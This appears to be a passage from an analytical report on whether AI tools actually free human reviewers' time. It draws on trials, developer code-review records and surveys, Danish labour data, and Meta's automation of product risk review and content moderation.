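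People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more *valuable* their work had become was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The two measures can differ because people can be faster at tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing.

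Even the lower numbers may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also lean towards enthusiasts. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The tools have changed too much for anyone to correct such claims by subtracting a fixed 40 percentage points. Still, a staffing offset based on people's own estimates of the time they save relies on the measure that failed most clearly when checked against measured times.

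### Checking everything: the GDPval calculation

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) examines how much time AI can still save if an expert checks every output. It uses a set of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, professionals compared AI output with a human expert's work, both unlabelled. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, so it is 90 times faster. OpenAI's announcement, which Lijo quotes, described the leading models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts".

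That comparison leaves out the human work that follows. Suppose an expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The average time is then

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the share of drafts that pass, and *H* is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. Graders took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work, and they preferred GPT-5's version to the human one 39% of the time. With these numbers the average is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as an expert working alone. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one passes, the average falls to about 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast.

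Patwardhan and colleagues give the same figures for three of OpenAI's other models:

| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's work | Speed-up, model time only | Speed-up, one draft then redo | Speed-up, repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

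GPT-4o is the quickest model but the worst one to work with. An expert who relied on it would be slower than one who ignored it, and would take more than twice as long if they kept asking for new drafts. Because reviewing a draft takes 27% as long as doing the task, slightly more than 27% of drafts must pass review for the expert to save any time.

Models newer than GPT-5 presumably write drafts that pass review more often, as stronger models do. If 80% of drafts passed, the expert would spend 194 minutes per task and be about twice as fast. But as Lijo points out, even if every draft passed, the expert would be only 3.6 times as fast. Any further saving would have to come from quicker review.

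Some of the assumptions understate the benefit of using the model. The expert redoes every draft that loses to the human version, although graders most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable but weaker. The calculation also leaves out the time normally spent reviewing a human's work. Other assumptions overstate the benefit, because the reviewer never misses an error and serious mistakes do no extra harm. Graders rated GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic about 3% of the time. The researchers did not test this way of working in a trial. They combined times they had obtained separately, and the 404 minutes came from experts' own reports, which other experts checked.

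The 109 minutes of review may be the most useful number here for estimating a staffing offset, because a company that gives such tasks to AI may need fewer expert hours in total but more hours of review.

### Stronger models and the people who edit their work

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested whether people produce better work as the models improve, in an experiment at Yale with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did a task typical of their profession, such as evaluating vendor contracts, either without AI or with one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the results out of seven, and participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of five or more.

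Having access to a model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 and increased base pay per minute, which rises when people finish sooner, by 81%. Each year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8%. The gains were mostly in analysis and writing. For tasks that required several steps with other software, Merali couldn't distinguish the gain in speed from zero, though participants had only a basic chatbot.

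Quality followed a different pattern. On the analysis and writing tasks, people with AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they had. The models' answers without human involvement got steadily better, and the best scored above six. People therefore improved weak models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

The trial doesn't show that human review cancels the benefit of better AI in general. The time savings continued to grow. The participants were also doing the task with a chatbot's help rather than checking someone else's finished work. Their pay rewarded finishing quickly but gave them no reason to aim higher than a five. And an overall grade isn't a count of errors, so a person could make a report less polished while removing its one harmful claim.

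By contrast, Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, an earlier paper with the same main title, found that 300 professional translators did get better grades with stronger models. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations and speed by 12.3%.

If the Yale result carries over to review, assigning the freed experts to check the strongest models' output could take a lot of their time and improve little. The benefit would depend on whether the experts can find faults that the models miss, which an average grade doesn't measure.

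Dell'Acqua and colleagues counted wrong answers in an experiment with management consultants that Lijo re-analyses. They deliberately chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got it right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some instruction in using it took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60% of the time. The GPT-4 group saved 11.5 minutes each but gave about 24 more wrong answers per hundred, so using the tool saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

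AI can also make work slower but better. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored higher on clinical reasoning. A comparison of time alone would favor the consultants' result over the physicians' because it would leave out the quality of the work.

### Why a trial can't follow the freed hours

These trials keep the amount of work fixed so that the comparison is fair. MASAI's two groups had the same number of women, and METR's developers had to list their tasks before randomization. The trials therefore can't measure the growth in volume that often follows when a tool reduces the effort each task takes. Even breast screening can grow, since guidelines now recommend it for some women in their forties and early seventies. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a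 German study, predicts that this change will increase the reading workload.

Most of the trials are also short. Merali's tasks took under an hour, and METR found no clear learning effect in developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. MASAI is an exception, since it enrolled women for twenty months and followed them for two years to see whether missed cancers appeared. Radiologists who have relied on the same software for five years may check less carefully than those who know they are in a trial. Lijo's model of checking predicts this over-trust, which could take a long time to develop.

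Most importantly, these trials usually randomize tasks, patients or individual workers, while managers make decisions about teams. In the MASAI mammography trial, a radiologist could read mammograms from both groups in the same morning, so a staff roster could not show which group's saved time went into a harder case later that day.

To find out whether reviewers spend freed time on oversight, researchers would have to assign whole teams to work with or without the software. They could give it to eight of Norway's 16 breast centres, have the other eight wait a year, and record the hours that radiologists in both groups spend on a task named in advance. But the software would free only about 37 days at the average centre, and the centres range from one radiologist position to more than ten. Ordinary staff changes could easily hide an effect of that size, so a convincing trial would need far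 more centres than Norway has.

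## Workplace records and surveys of review load

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of human review. A programmer who wants to change shared code opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits that colleagues comment on and approve before it takes effect. The records show who took each step and when, so researchers can follow a whole organisation for years and observe the growth in volume that controlled trials leave out.

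### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (those accepted into the shared code) per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use. He and colleagues don't mention any promise to free reviewers, but the case shows how much automated review can relieve people when volume grows quickly.

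The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. These figures imply that the number of active developers also grew by a factor of about 1.5, so the extra reviewers seem to have come from a larger workforce and not from a decision to move developers to review.

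The company kept up mainly by having software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Substantive reviews, which He and colleagues identify by a human-written comment, fell from about 39% to 21% of pull requests, while silent approvals stayed at about half.

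Because the total grew so much, these falling percentages hide a rise in human reviewing. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate there were about 310 at the end, which gives roughly these numbers:

| Human review received | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

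People commented on about two thirds more changes than before and silently approved almost three times as many. Even so, about nine times as many changes went through without any human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A few reviewers did far more.

The doubled load appears to be the number of all pull requests, including those that no person reviewed, divided by the number of reviewers. If we count only the pull requests that people reviewed, each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many as before.

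On the same-volume baseline, this still looks like a saving. People reviewed 211 of the 310 pull requests. At the earlier rate of 89% they would have reviewed 276, so they avoided almost a quarter of those reviews. On the prior-staffing baseline there is no saving, because people reviewed 2.4 times as many pull requests as before.

The records count reviews but don't show how long anyone spent reading. Total review time could have fallen if people had become more than 2.4 times as fast. But the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so a review of the same depth would probably have taken longer. Developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. These figures include coding and overstate the change in working time, since every extra pull request leaves extra time stamps. Still, they are no sign that anyone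 had time to spare. Managers' output rose most when they adopted AI, by about 86%, so some of the people with the most authority to stop a bad change were also adding to the review queue.

Careful review also became slower. He and colleagues measured the time from a developer's first saved edit to the final decision. Among pull requests with a substantive review, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before volume surged, 114 hours at the peak and around 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, this threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell because fewer of them went through the slow queue.

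Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final decision than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. That time includes waiting, so reviewers may not have spent 20% more time working on them.

### Whether the missing reviews mattered

Skipping human reviews would make sense if they rarely found anything. Half of all pull requests got only a silent approval even before the mandate, and Lijo's model of checking implies that people should stop reviewing work once errors are rare enough. If the company had reached that point, it could have moved reviewers to riskier code without losing much.

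Some of the evidence fits this view. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and AI-written ones were merged as often as others. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined a little. In the week after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. This suggests that the author was busier in general, not that there was more to repair.

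These measures can miss a lot of escaped errors. The merge rate can stay high because reviewers have become lenient. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, and people were reading a smaller share of the code. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, but the number of all pull requests rose 1.8 times, so the share that were reverted fell. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. He and colleagues had no data on customer-facing failures or on how hard the code had become to maintain. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly but that they can't rule out some harm.

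The trends in review load come from a single company, and He and colleagues describe them without estimating what caused them. The workforce grew over the period, and towards the end the company began to approve some changes automatically. Some of the comments may also have been trivial. AI doesn't explain all of the extra volume, since the main estimate is that it raised a developer's output 1.46 times.

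The company also had generous budgets and many new projects, which made it unusually well placed to produce more with AI. He and colleagues therefore treat its gain in output as an upper bound. A company whose output grows by 20% would put much less pressure on its reviewers, and automated review might then leave some of them with spare time.

### Faster reviews and unrelieved reviewers

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. They don't name the company, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth was an intern there. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, so the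 sample may lean towards those with strong feelings about the subject.

Of the 322 people who answered a question about the content of their reviews, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. This seems like the move to harder work that staffing offsets are supposed to bring.

The interviews suggest several reasons for the shift. Some reviewers could stop looking for small defects because AI had already caught them. Others concentrated on the design because they no longer had time to read everything. In some teams, the design discussion had moved into code review. Authors there used to agree on a design before writing the code, but AI now lets them build it first and have colleagues review both together. Reviewers in all these situations could truthfully agree with the survey statement, but only those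 who no longer had to look for small defects had gained any time.

Other answers suggest that many reviewers were under pressure:

- 60% said they met oversized pull requests more often than before AI began writing code, and 13% said less often.
- 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, and 19% said less often.
- 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often.
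- 56% said review left them more mentally drained, and 24% disagreed.

Respondents reported some improvement, with 47% saying that descriptions without the necessary context had become rarer and 20% saying they had become more common. The interviewees were more negative than the survey respondents about repeated mistakes and authors who ignored feedback. Newman and colleagues think this may be because the interviewees did more reviewing. If so, a survey average would understate the problem for the experienced reviewers who are needed for difficult cases.

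Review may also be getting worse at training people. Respondents agreed by 62% to 19% that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, partly because authors often pass the comments to an AI agent. A company that loses this training could have fewer competent people a few years later to move to hard cases.

In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% of respondents said AI review tools made their reviews faster and 11% said slower, while 78% thought quality had improved and 4% thought it had got worse. Yet 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier.

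Newman and colleagues gave some respondents a questionnaire on AI tools and others one on review problems. Because the questions about speed and keeping up went to different people, the data can't show whether those who felt faster were also falling behind.

Both answers could be true of the same person, though. Suppose a reviewer gets 24 pull requests a week and spends 20 minutes on each, which takes eight hours. An AI tool that cuts each review to 15 minutes would free two hours if the number of pull requests stayed the same. But if AI also helps colleagues write more code and 36 pull requests arrive, the reviews take nine hours, an hour more than before. In this example, the saving disappears once volume has grown by a third.

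When Newman and colleagues asked respondents how they had adapted, 34% said they had set aside more time for review. The reported gains in speed are also uncertain because they are based on perception, and the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

The interviewees also described pressures that left them less time for review. One felt that leaders assumed AI could finish a job in 40 minutes and left review out of the estimate. Another said they had to merge three pull requests a week. When managers count merged code but not careful reviews, people will probably spend the time a tool saves on writing more code.

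### Why the correlation can't settle cause

Newman and colleagues looked at whether and how often respondents had used AI for review, and whether and how often they had seen AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed. None of these measures was associated with less difficulty in keeping up, or with a smaller increase in difficulty since AI began writing code. We might expect such associations if AI review tools relieved people. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

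Overloaded reviewers have the most reason to try AI tools, so this finding doesn't show that the tools are useless or that they cause the difficulty in keeping up. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. Suppose the agent cut that to five hours, while a colleague with two hours of reviews a day didn't use AI. The interviewee would still have more trouble keeping up, so a survey taken at one time would link AI use to difficulty even though the agent saved three hours a day.

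A team that writes most of its code with AI may also produce both more pull requests and more AI comments, so its reviewers could see many AI comments and struggle to keep up without the comments being the cause. The survey also had few people without AI review experience to serve as a comparison, since 82% of respondents had used AI for review and only 1% had no experience of it at all. A modest benefit might not show up in ratings of how difficult it is to keep up.

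Researchers would need to know how many pull requests each reviewer received before and after getting the tool, or assign the tool to some teams at random, to separate these explanations. The survey is evidence against the stronger claim that giving reviewers AI is enough to relieve them, because almost everyone at this company had access to AI and most respondents still found it harder to keep up than before.

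### The work that AI reviewers create

Somebody also has to judge an AI reviewer's comments, which adds to the hours in the workload formula. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% of respondents who answered questions about AI comments had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Respondents also reported problems that arose at least half the time: 54% said that AI missed important problems, 28% said that its feedback was difficult or slow to verify, and 46% worried that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI.

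*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations about particular passages of code in 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 specific code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of the 25,673 suggested by people.

AI and human reviewers therefore each made about 14,500 suggestions that developers used. The AI suggestions could save time where a person would otherwise have had to make them. But AI reviewers also made about 73,000 suggestions that developers didn't use, compared with about 11,000 from people. Reading the 73,000 for one minute each would take over 1,200 hours. The actual time may be much lower, because about 86% of the conversations that AI started ended after its first comment, and developers may have ignored many of those comments. Some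 of the unused suggestions may also have been correct.

AI comments don't cover everything human reviewers do. More than 95% of them proposed improvements or pointed out defects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand the change, such as asking why the author had removed something. These questions are part of the higher-level review that AI is supposed to give people more time for.

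Zhong and colleagues also found that conversations had 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed human-written code. The average conversation about human-written code had 1.76 comments, so the increase is only about one extra comment for every five conversations. The count includes the AI agent's replies, so reviewers may not have written more themselves. The figure is also based on only 6,519 of the conversations, since people rarely reviewed AI-written code in these projects.

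A single case can still waste a lot of time. In one 16-turn conversation, an AI agent offered to split off part of its work into a separate pull request, and the reviewer later found out that the agent couldn't create one.

He and colleagues found a similarly modest difference. AI-written pull requests at their company drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size but did not go through more rounds of revision. A team can probably handle spending 10% more review time on each AI-written change. Tripling the number of changes is a much bigger problem, even if each one is as easy to review as before.

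### What reviewers say would help

Newman and colleagues asked which remedies, apart from AI review tools, respondents had used or seen others use, and which two had helped most. These are some of the answers:

| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose of a change and the decisions behind it | 36% | 26% |
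| Teams write down what people know about the code but haven't documented | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when the work is ready | 41% | 15% |
| Managers assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Reviewers get training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

The two most popular remedies add to authors' work. An author who spends 10 minutes checking and explaining a change might save two reviewers 15 minutes each. The reviewers save 30 minutes in total, but the net saving is only 20, and at most software companies the authors and reviewers are largely the same people. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through rounds of AI review before they involve a colleague, but warn that this may not by itself free reviewers for higher-level concerns, because authors and reviewers look at a change from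 different perspectives.

The table is biased towards remedies that are already common. Only 12% of respondents had used or seen training and knowledge-sharing sessions, yet 10% put them among the two most helpful remedies, which suggests that most people who had tried them found them helpful.

Few overloaded reviewers chose extra people or hours, perhaps because the increases they had seen were too small, or because extra time helps little when nobody can explain what a change is for. But when Newman and colleagues asked how people managed their own attention, setting aside more time for review ranked about as high as being selective within a pull request. All of these are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether review improved.

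*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, also found that reviewers want more from code authors. The findings mostly concern the conditions under which people are willing to review AI-written code. Respondents wanted a change of limited size, a reason for it that fitted the project, and evidence beyond the automated tests. They also wanted an identifiable person who would answer questions and maintain the code once it was in use.

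If authors leave these things out, reviewers have to supply them. Rahman and colleagues call this missing work "reviewability debt". A company that counts only the time authors save with AI would miss this debt when it calculates its net saving. Tate and Yang describe a similar shift between writers and reviewers, in which part of the time one person saves becomes work for another.

### Saved time in other occupations

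Few other occupations leave such complete records of review, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked survey answers from about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to monthly government records of earnings and hours. They ran the survey in late 2024 and chose 11 occupations in which AI chatbots seemed especially useful, including accountants, teachers, legal professionals and customer support staff.

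Many workers said chatbots saved them time. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a chatbot and trained people to use it, 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Among chatbot users generally, 85% said they had put saved time into other tasks, about 30% back into the tasks where they had saved it, and fewer than 10% into more breaks or leisure. Some people evidently gave more than one answer.

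The 85% is weaker evidence of reallocation than it looks because, like the survey figure from the Australian Copilot trial, it doesn't show how many hours people moved. "Other tasks" could also range from handling a difficult complaint to answering more e-mail.

Chatbots also created work. About 8% of users had entirely new tasks where the employer had done nothing to promote chatbots, and about 17% did where it had. Quality review, ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks. If each user with new work had taken on one new task, at most about 6% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots would have gained oversight work. Most of it would be checking AI output, which reduces the net saving.

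Some of the new work went to people who had saved no time. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new tasks, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard measured chatbots' effect on hours by comparing users with similar workers who didn't use them, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours by December 2024 and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. FlowingData (2025) reported that the first version of the study ruled out effects larger than 1%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed their staffing no differently from other workplaces.

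Chatbots had therefore not led to noticeable job cuts or shorter working weeks in these occupations by the end of 2024. This rules out one common way of diverting saved time and is compatible with the workers' claim that they moved to other tasks. But payroll records show how long people worked, not what they worked on. The result would look the same if people had overestimated their savings or used the time to produce more of the same work. The study also covers a period before AI agents that carry out whole tasks became common, so it can't show how those agents have affected hours.

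The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in the autumn of 2025. Only 20% had reduced their staff because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and handled more customers, which suggests that more output was the usual result in customer service. For those 55%, the saving may exist only on the same-volume baseline. The survey also found that 42% were hiring for new AI-related jobs.

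The stable staffing may not last. In Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025), more than 80% of the organisations surveyed expected to reduce service staff, four times the share that had done so. Gartner has also predicted that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027, but the survey doesn't test that prediction.

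These figures need caution because Gartner sells research and advice to the kind of managers it surveys, and because the managers are describing their own decisions. The impression readers get also depends on which result from the survey Gartner puts first. On 27 April 2026, Gartner (2026) announced that 31% of service leaders had made or were planning layoffs because of AI by early 2027. A day later, it led with the 85% who were expanding the responsibilities of their staff and moved the layoffs further down. Neither figure shows how many hours anyone gained for harder work, since a manager can add complex cases to someone's job description without taking away any routine calls.

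## Automated risk review and content moderation at Meta, and a reversal at a bank

Meta's product risk review is one of the few cases in which outsiders can follow a promise about reviewers from the first plans to the job cuts. The reviewers also had the authority to intervene, because product teams needed their approval before a launch.

### Risk review before and after automation

For years, reviewers at Meta checked new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before release to see whether they could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that people had done almost all of this work and that Meta's internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of it.

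Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, which describes the privacy part of the review as of about 2024, reports that Meta reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month. Experts from several departments assessed a project's risks and decided what had to change before launch, and a disagreement could go up to the chief executive. Software already helped by drawing on past reviews of similar projects, so the change in 2025 was less abrupt than the 90% figure suggests.

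Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team confirms that it has met the requirements and can then launch. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks or those where the product team wants more feedback, but human review is no longer the default. According to Allyn and Bond, the product teams now decide whether a project gets it.

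This last change could matter more than the speed. In the workload models, software escalates the cases it can't settle, but here the decision to ask for a human review rests partly with people who want to launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. Meta says privacy is a core part of how it evaluates its engineering teams. If Krieger is right, a low number of escalations would look like a large saving in reviewers' time even though some difficult cases never reached an expert. Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions, which could catch such cases if the audits are frequent enough.

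Meta can't stop reviewing its products for privacy risks. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has supervised Meta's handling of personal data since an agreement in 2012. Meta paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that agreement. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the 2019 settlement also brought stricter privacy controls and independent audits every other year until 2039. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that products must go through a privacy review because of the agreement with the agency.

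When a company has a duty to review its products, the number of reviews depends on the number of launches, which may well rise when decisions are instant. But the duty doesn't by itself determine how many hours people spend on each review, so Meta could perhaps meet it with far fewer reviewers if the regulator and the auditors accept what the software does.

### Meta's reply

In its statement at the time, Meta promised little about staffing. Burleigh (2025), in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*, quotes a spokesperson who said that technology would add consistency to low-risk decisions and that Meta would rely on people for "rigorous assessments and oversight of novel or complex issues". Meta could keep that promise without having reviewers spend any more time on difficult cases. NPR's documents also cast some doubt on the "low-risk" label, since Meta was considering automation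 for AI safety, risks to young people, and the spread of violent content and falsehoods.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, went further and accused NPR of "unfortunate mischaracterizations". "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, adding that humans still controlled the process. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. He argued that people write the rules ahead of time and software applies them. For example, the software might check a new product against human-written rules on deleting data before a final human review. Issues that the software flags, or that the rules don't cover, also go to people.

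Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a human decision. If an expert decides once that products must delete a certain kind of data after 90 days, and software applies the rule to 500 products, a person has in some sense controlled all 500 outcomes. But nobody has looked at the 500 products, and a problem the expert didn't foresee will get through every time. The rule may still be an excellent use of the expert's time, but it isn't evidence of more oversight capacity. The two accounts also differ on a factual point that Sherman's reply doesn't settle. His example ends with a person reviewing the product, whereas the process in NPR's documents usually ends with the product team's own confirmation.

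Meta's *Privacy progress update*, a newer version of its privacy page, is more explicit about freed time. It states that automating the "rote aspects" of risk management frees privacy experts for "novel, complex or compounding regulatory challenges". It also describes new work for senior experts, who decide critical questions about products that the existing requirements don't cover and then turn their decisions into requirements. Any estimate of the net time saved has to account for upkeep, including writing and updating hundreds of such requirements.

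### The job cuts of October 2025

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) describes a memo in which Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told employees that technology could now handle many routine risk decisions, which allowed teams to focus on "complex" and "high-impact" work. "As a result," he wrote, "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did." A spokesperson confirmed the cuts and said they reflected the maturity of the programme.

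The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* cites a New York Times report that Meta cut more than 100 people, a number Protti didn't give. Most of them reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. AI would review low-risk updates, with people auditing them afterwards, and people would still review anything with high or novel risks.

Automation may not be the only reason for the cuts. The Week mentions reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing down product development. Radical Compliance points out that Protti wrote about automated processes rather than AI, and that Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s. A company that has too many reviewers, or is frustrated with them, might cut 100 jobs even if automation hasn't saved that much work.

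The evidence is uneven across the four steps from a faster check to more oversight. An instant decision is quicker than a discussion among several experts, so reviewers very probably spend less time on each item, although product teams now spend time on questionnaires and confirmations. Protti claimed that compliance outcomes had also become more accurate, but Meta gave no error rates. There is no record of whether total hours fell once audits, escalations and rule-writing are counted, though the cuts suggest that managers believed they had.

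The third step has the best support, since more than 100 people amounts to whole posts rather than scattered minutes. Even so, an organisation can cut posts before it has reduced the work. To check the fourth step, we would need to know how many hours people spent on high-risk and novel products before and after the change, and Meta hasn't given either figure.

#### Can fewer reviewers mean more hours on hard cases?

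Job cuts don't prove that the promise failed. Take an invented risk organisation with 300 posts, of which 240 go to routine reviews and 60 to hard ones. It automates routine review and cuts 100 posts:

| Net saving on routine work | Posts left for hard cases | Share of staff time on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| No automation, no cuts | 60 | 20% |
| 160 posts | 120 | 60% |
| 100 posts | 60 | 30% |
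| 70 posts | 30 | 15% |

If the software saves the work of 160 staff, the organisation can cut 100 jobs and still double the time it spends on hard cases. If it saves the work of only 70, the same cut halves that time. The 100 lost jobs are diversion in both cases, but the first also leaves the time of 60 staff to reallocate to hard cases.

In the middle case, the remaining staff spend 30% of their time on hard cases instead of 20%, so a manager could truthfully write that automation lets the team focus on complex work. But the team spends the same total hours on hard cases as before. Protti's wording would fit either this outcome or a real increase in those hours.

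Meta may have been able to achieve the better outcome. The newer version of its privacy page lists an average of 1,800 risk reviews a month. If software settled 90% of them, 180 would be left for people, and about 42 full-time reviewers would be enough for one person to spend a full working week on each. This assumes that the right 180 reach them. Comparing the 1,800 with the earlier 1,400 doesn't reliably measure growth, because the older figure covers only privacy reviews, which Meta has since combined with other risk reviews.

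The two versions of the page don't provide a usable comparison of staff numbers. The older one opens with a figure of more than 3,000 people who focus primarily on privacy, probably a much wider group than the reviewers. The corresponding passage in the newer one gives no figure and mentions only significant investment in people.

Meta has since shown that it can move employees in large numbers. The Star's *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026), a Reuters report, describes layoffs and transfers that would affect about 20% of the workforce. Some of the transferred staff would join new units for applied AI engineering and for speeding up the adoption of AI agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* recounts Reuters' report of an earlier plan to shrink many teams by 60%, on the assumption that AI would let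 the remaining people do the job as well as before. These company-wide changes show how strongly other uses competed for any time that automation freed, but not what happened to risk reviewers in particular.

### Language models in content moderation

Meta made a similar promise about the people who check posts. In a quarterly report quoted by Allyn and Bond in May 2025, it said language models now took some posts out of human review when they almost certainly didn't break its rules. "This frees up capacity for our reviewers", it wrote, so that they could concentrate on posts more likely to break the rules.

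By March 2026, Meta also planned to use fewer reviewers. Meta (2026) announced that it would bring more advanced AI into content enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors, while "strengthening our internal systems and workforce". People would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as reports to law enforcement and appeals from users whose accounts it had disabled. Bloomberg's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) adds that Meta had long relied on thousands of contractors from companies such as Accenture, and that Meta didn't say which vendors it would drop.

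Bloomberg also quotes Meta as saying that the new systems "consistently perform better" than its current methods. In Meta's own announcement, this is a condition the systems must meet before Meta deploys them across its apps. Its early results were promising but limited. In one test, AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. In another, it found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Catching these scams improves safety but doesn't free any reviewers, because none were spending time on them.

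According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the Financial Times reported later in 2026 that language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, and that the company wanted them to handle nine out of ten for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of this shift to 2025.

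The models probably took over the simpler requests first, so handling half of the requests likely saves less than half of the reviewers' hours. Meta also seems to have used most of the savings to reduce its spending. The Financial Times's sources expected it to save billions of dollars a year, and the first people to lose their jobs worked for outside companies whose contracts weren't renewed. Meta denies that cost was the motive and says the aim is better quality.

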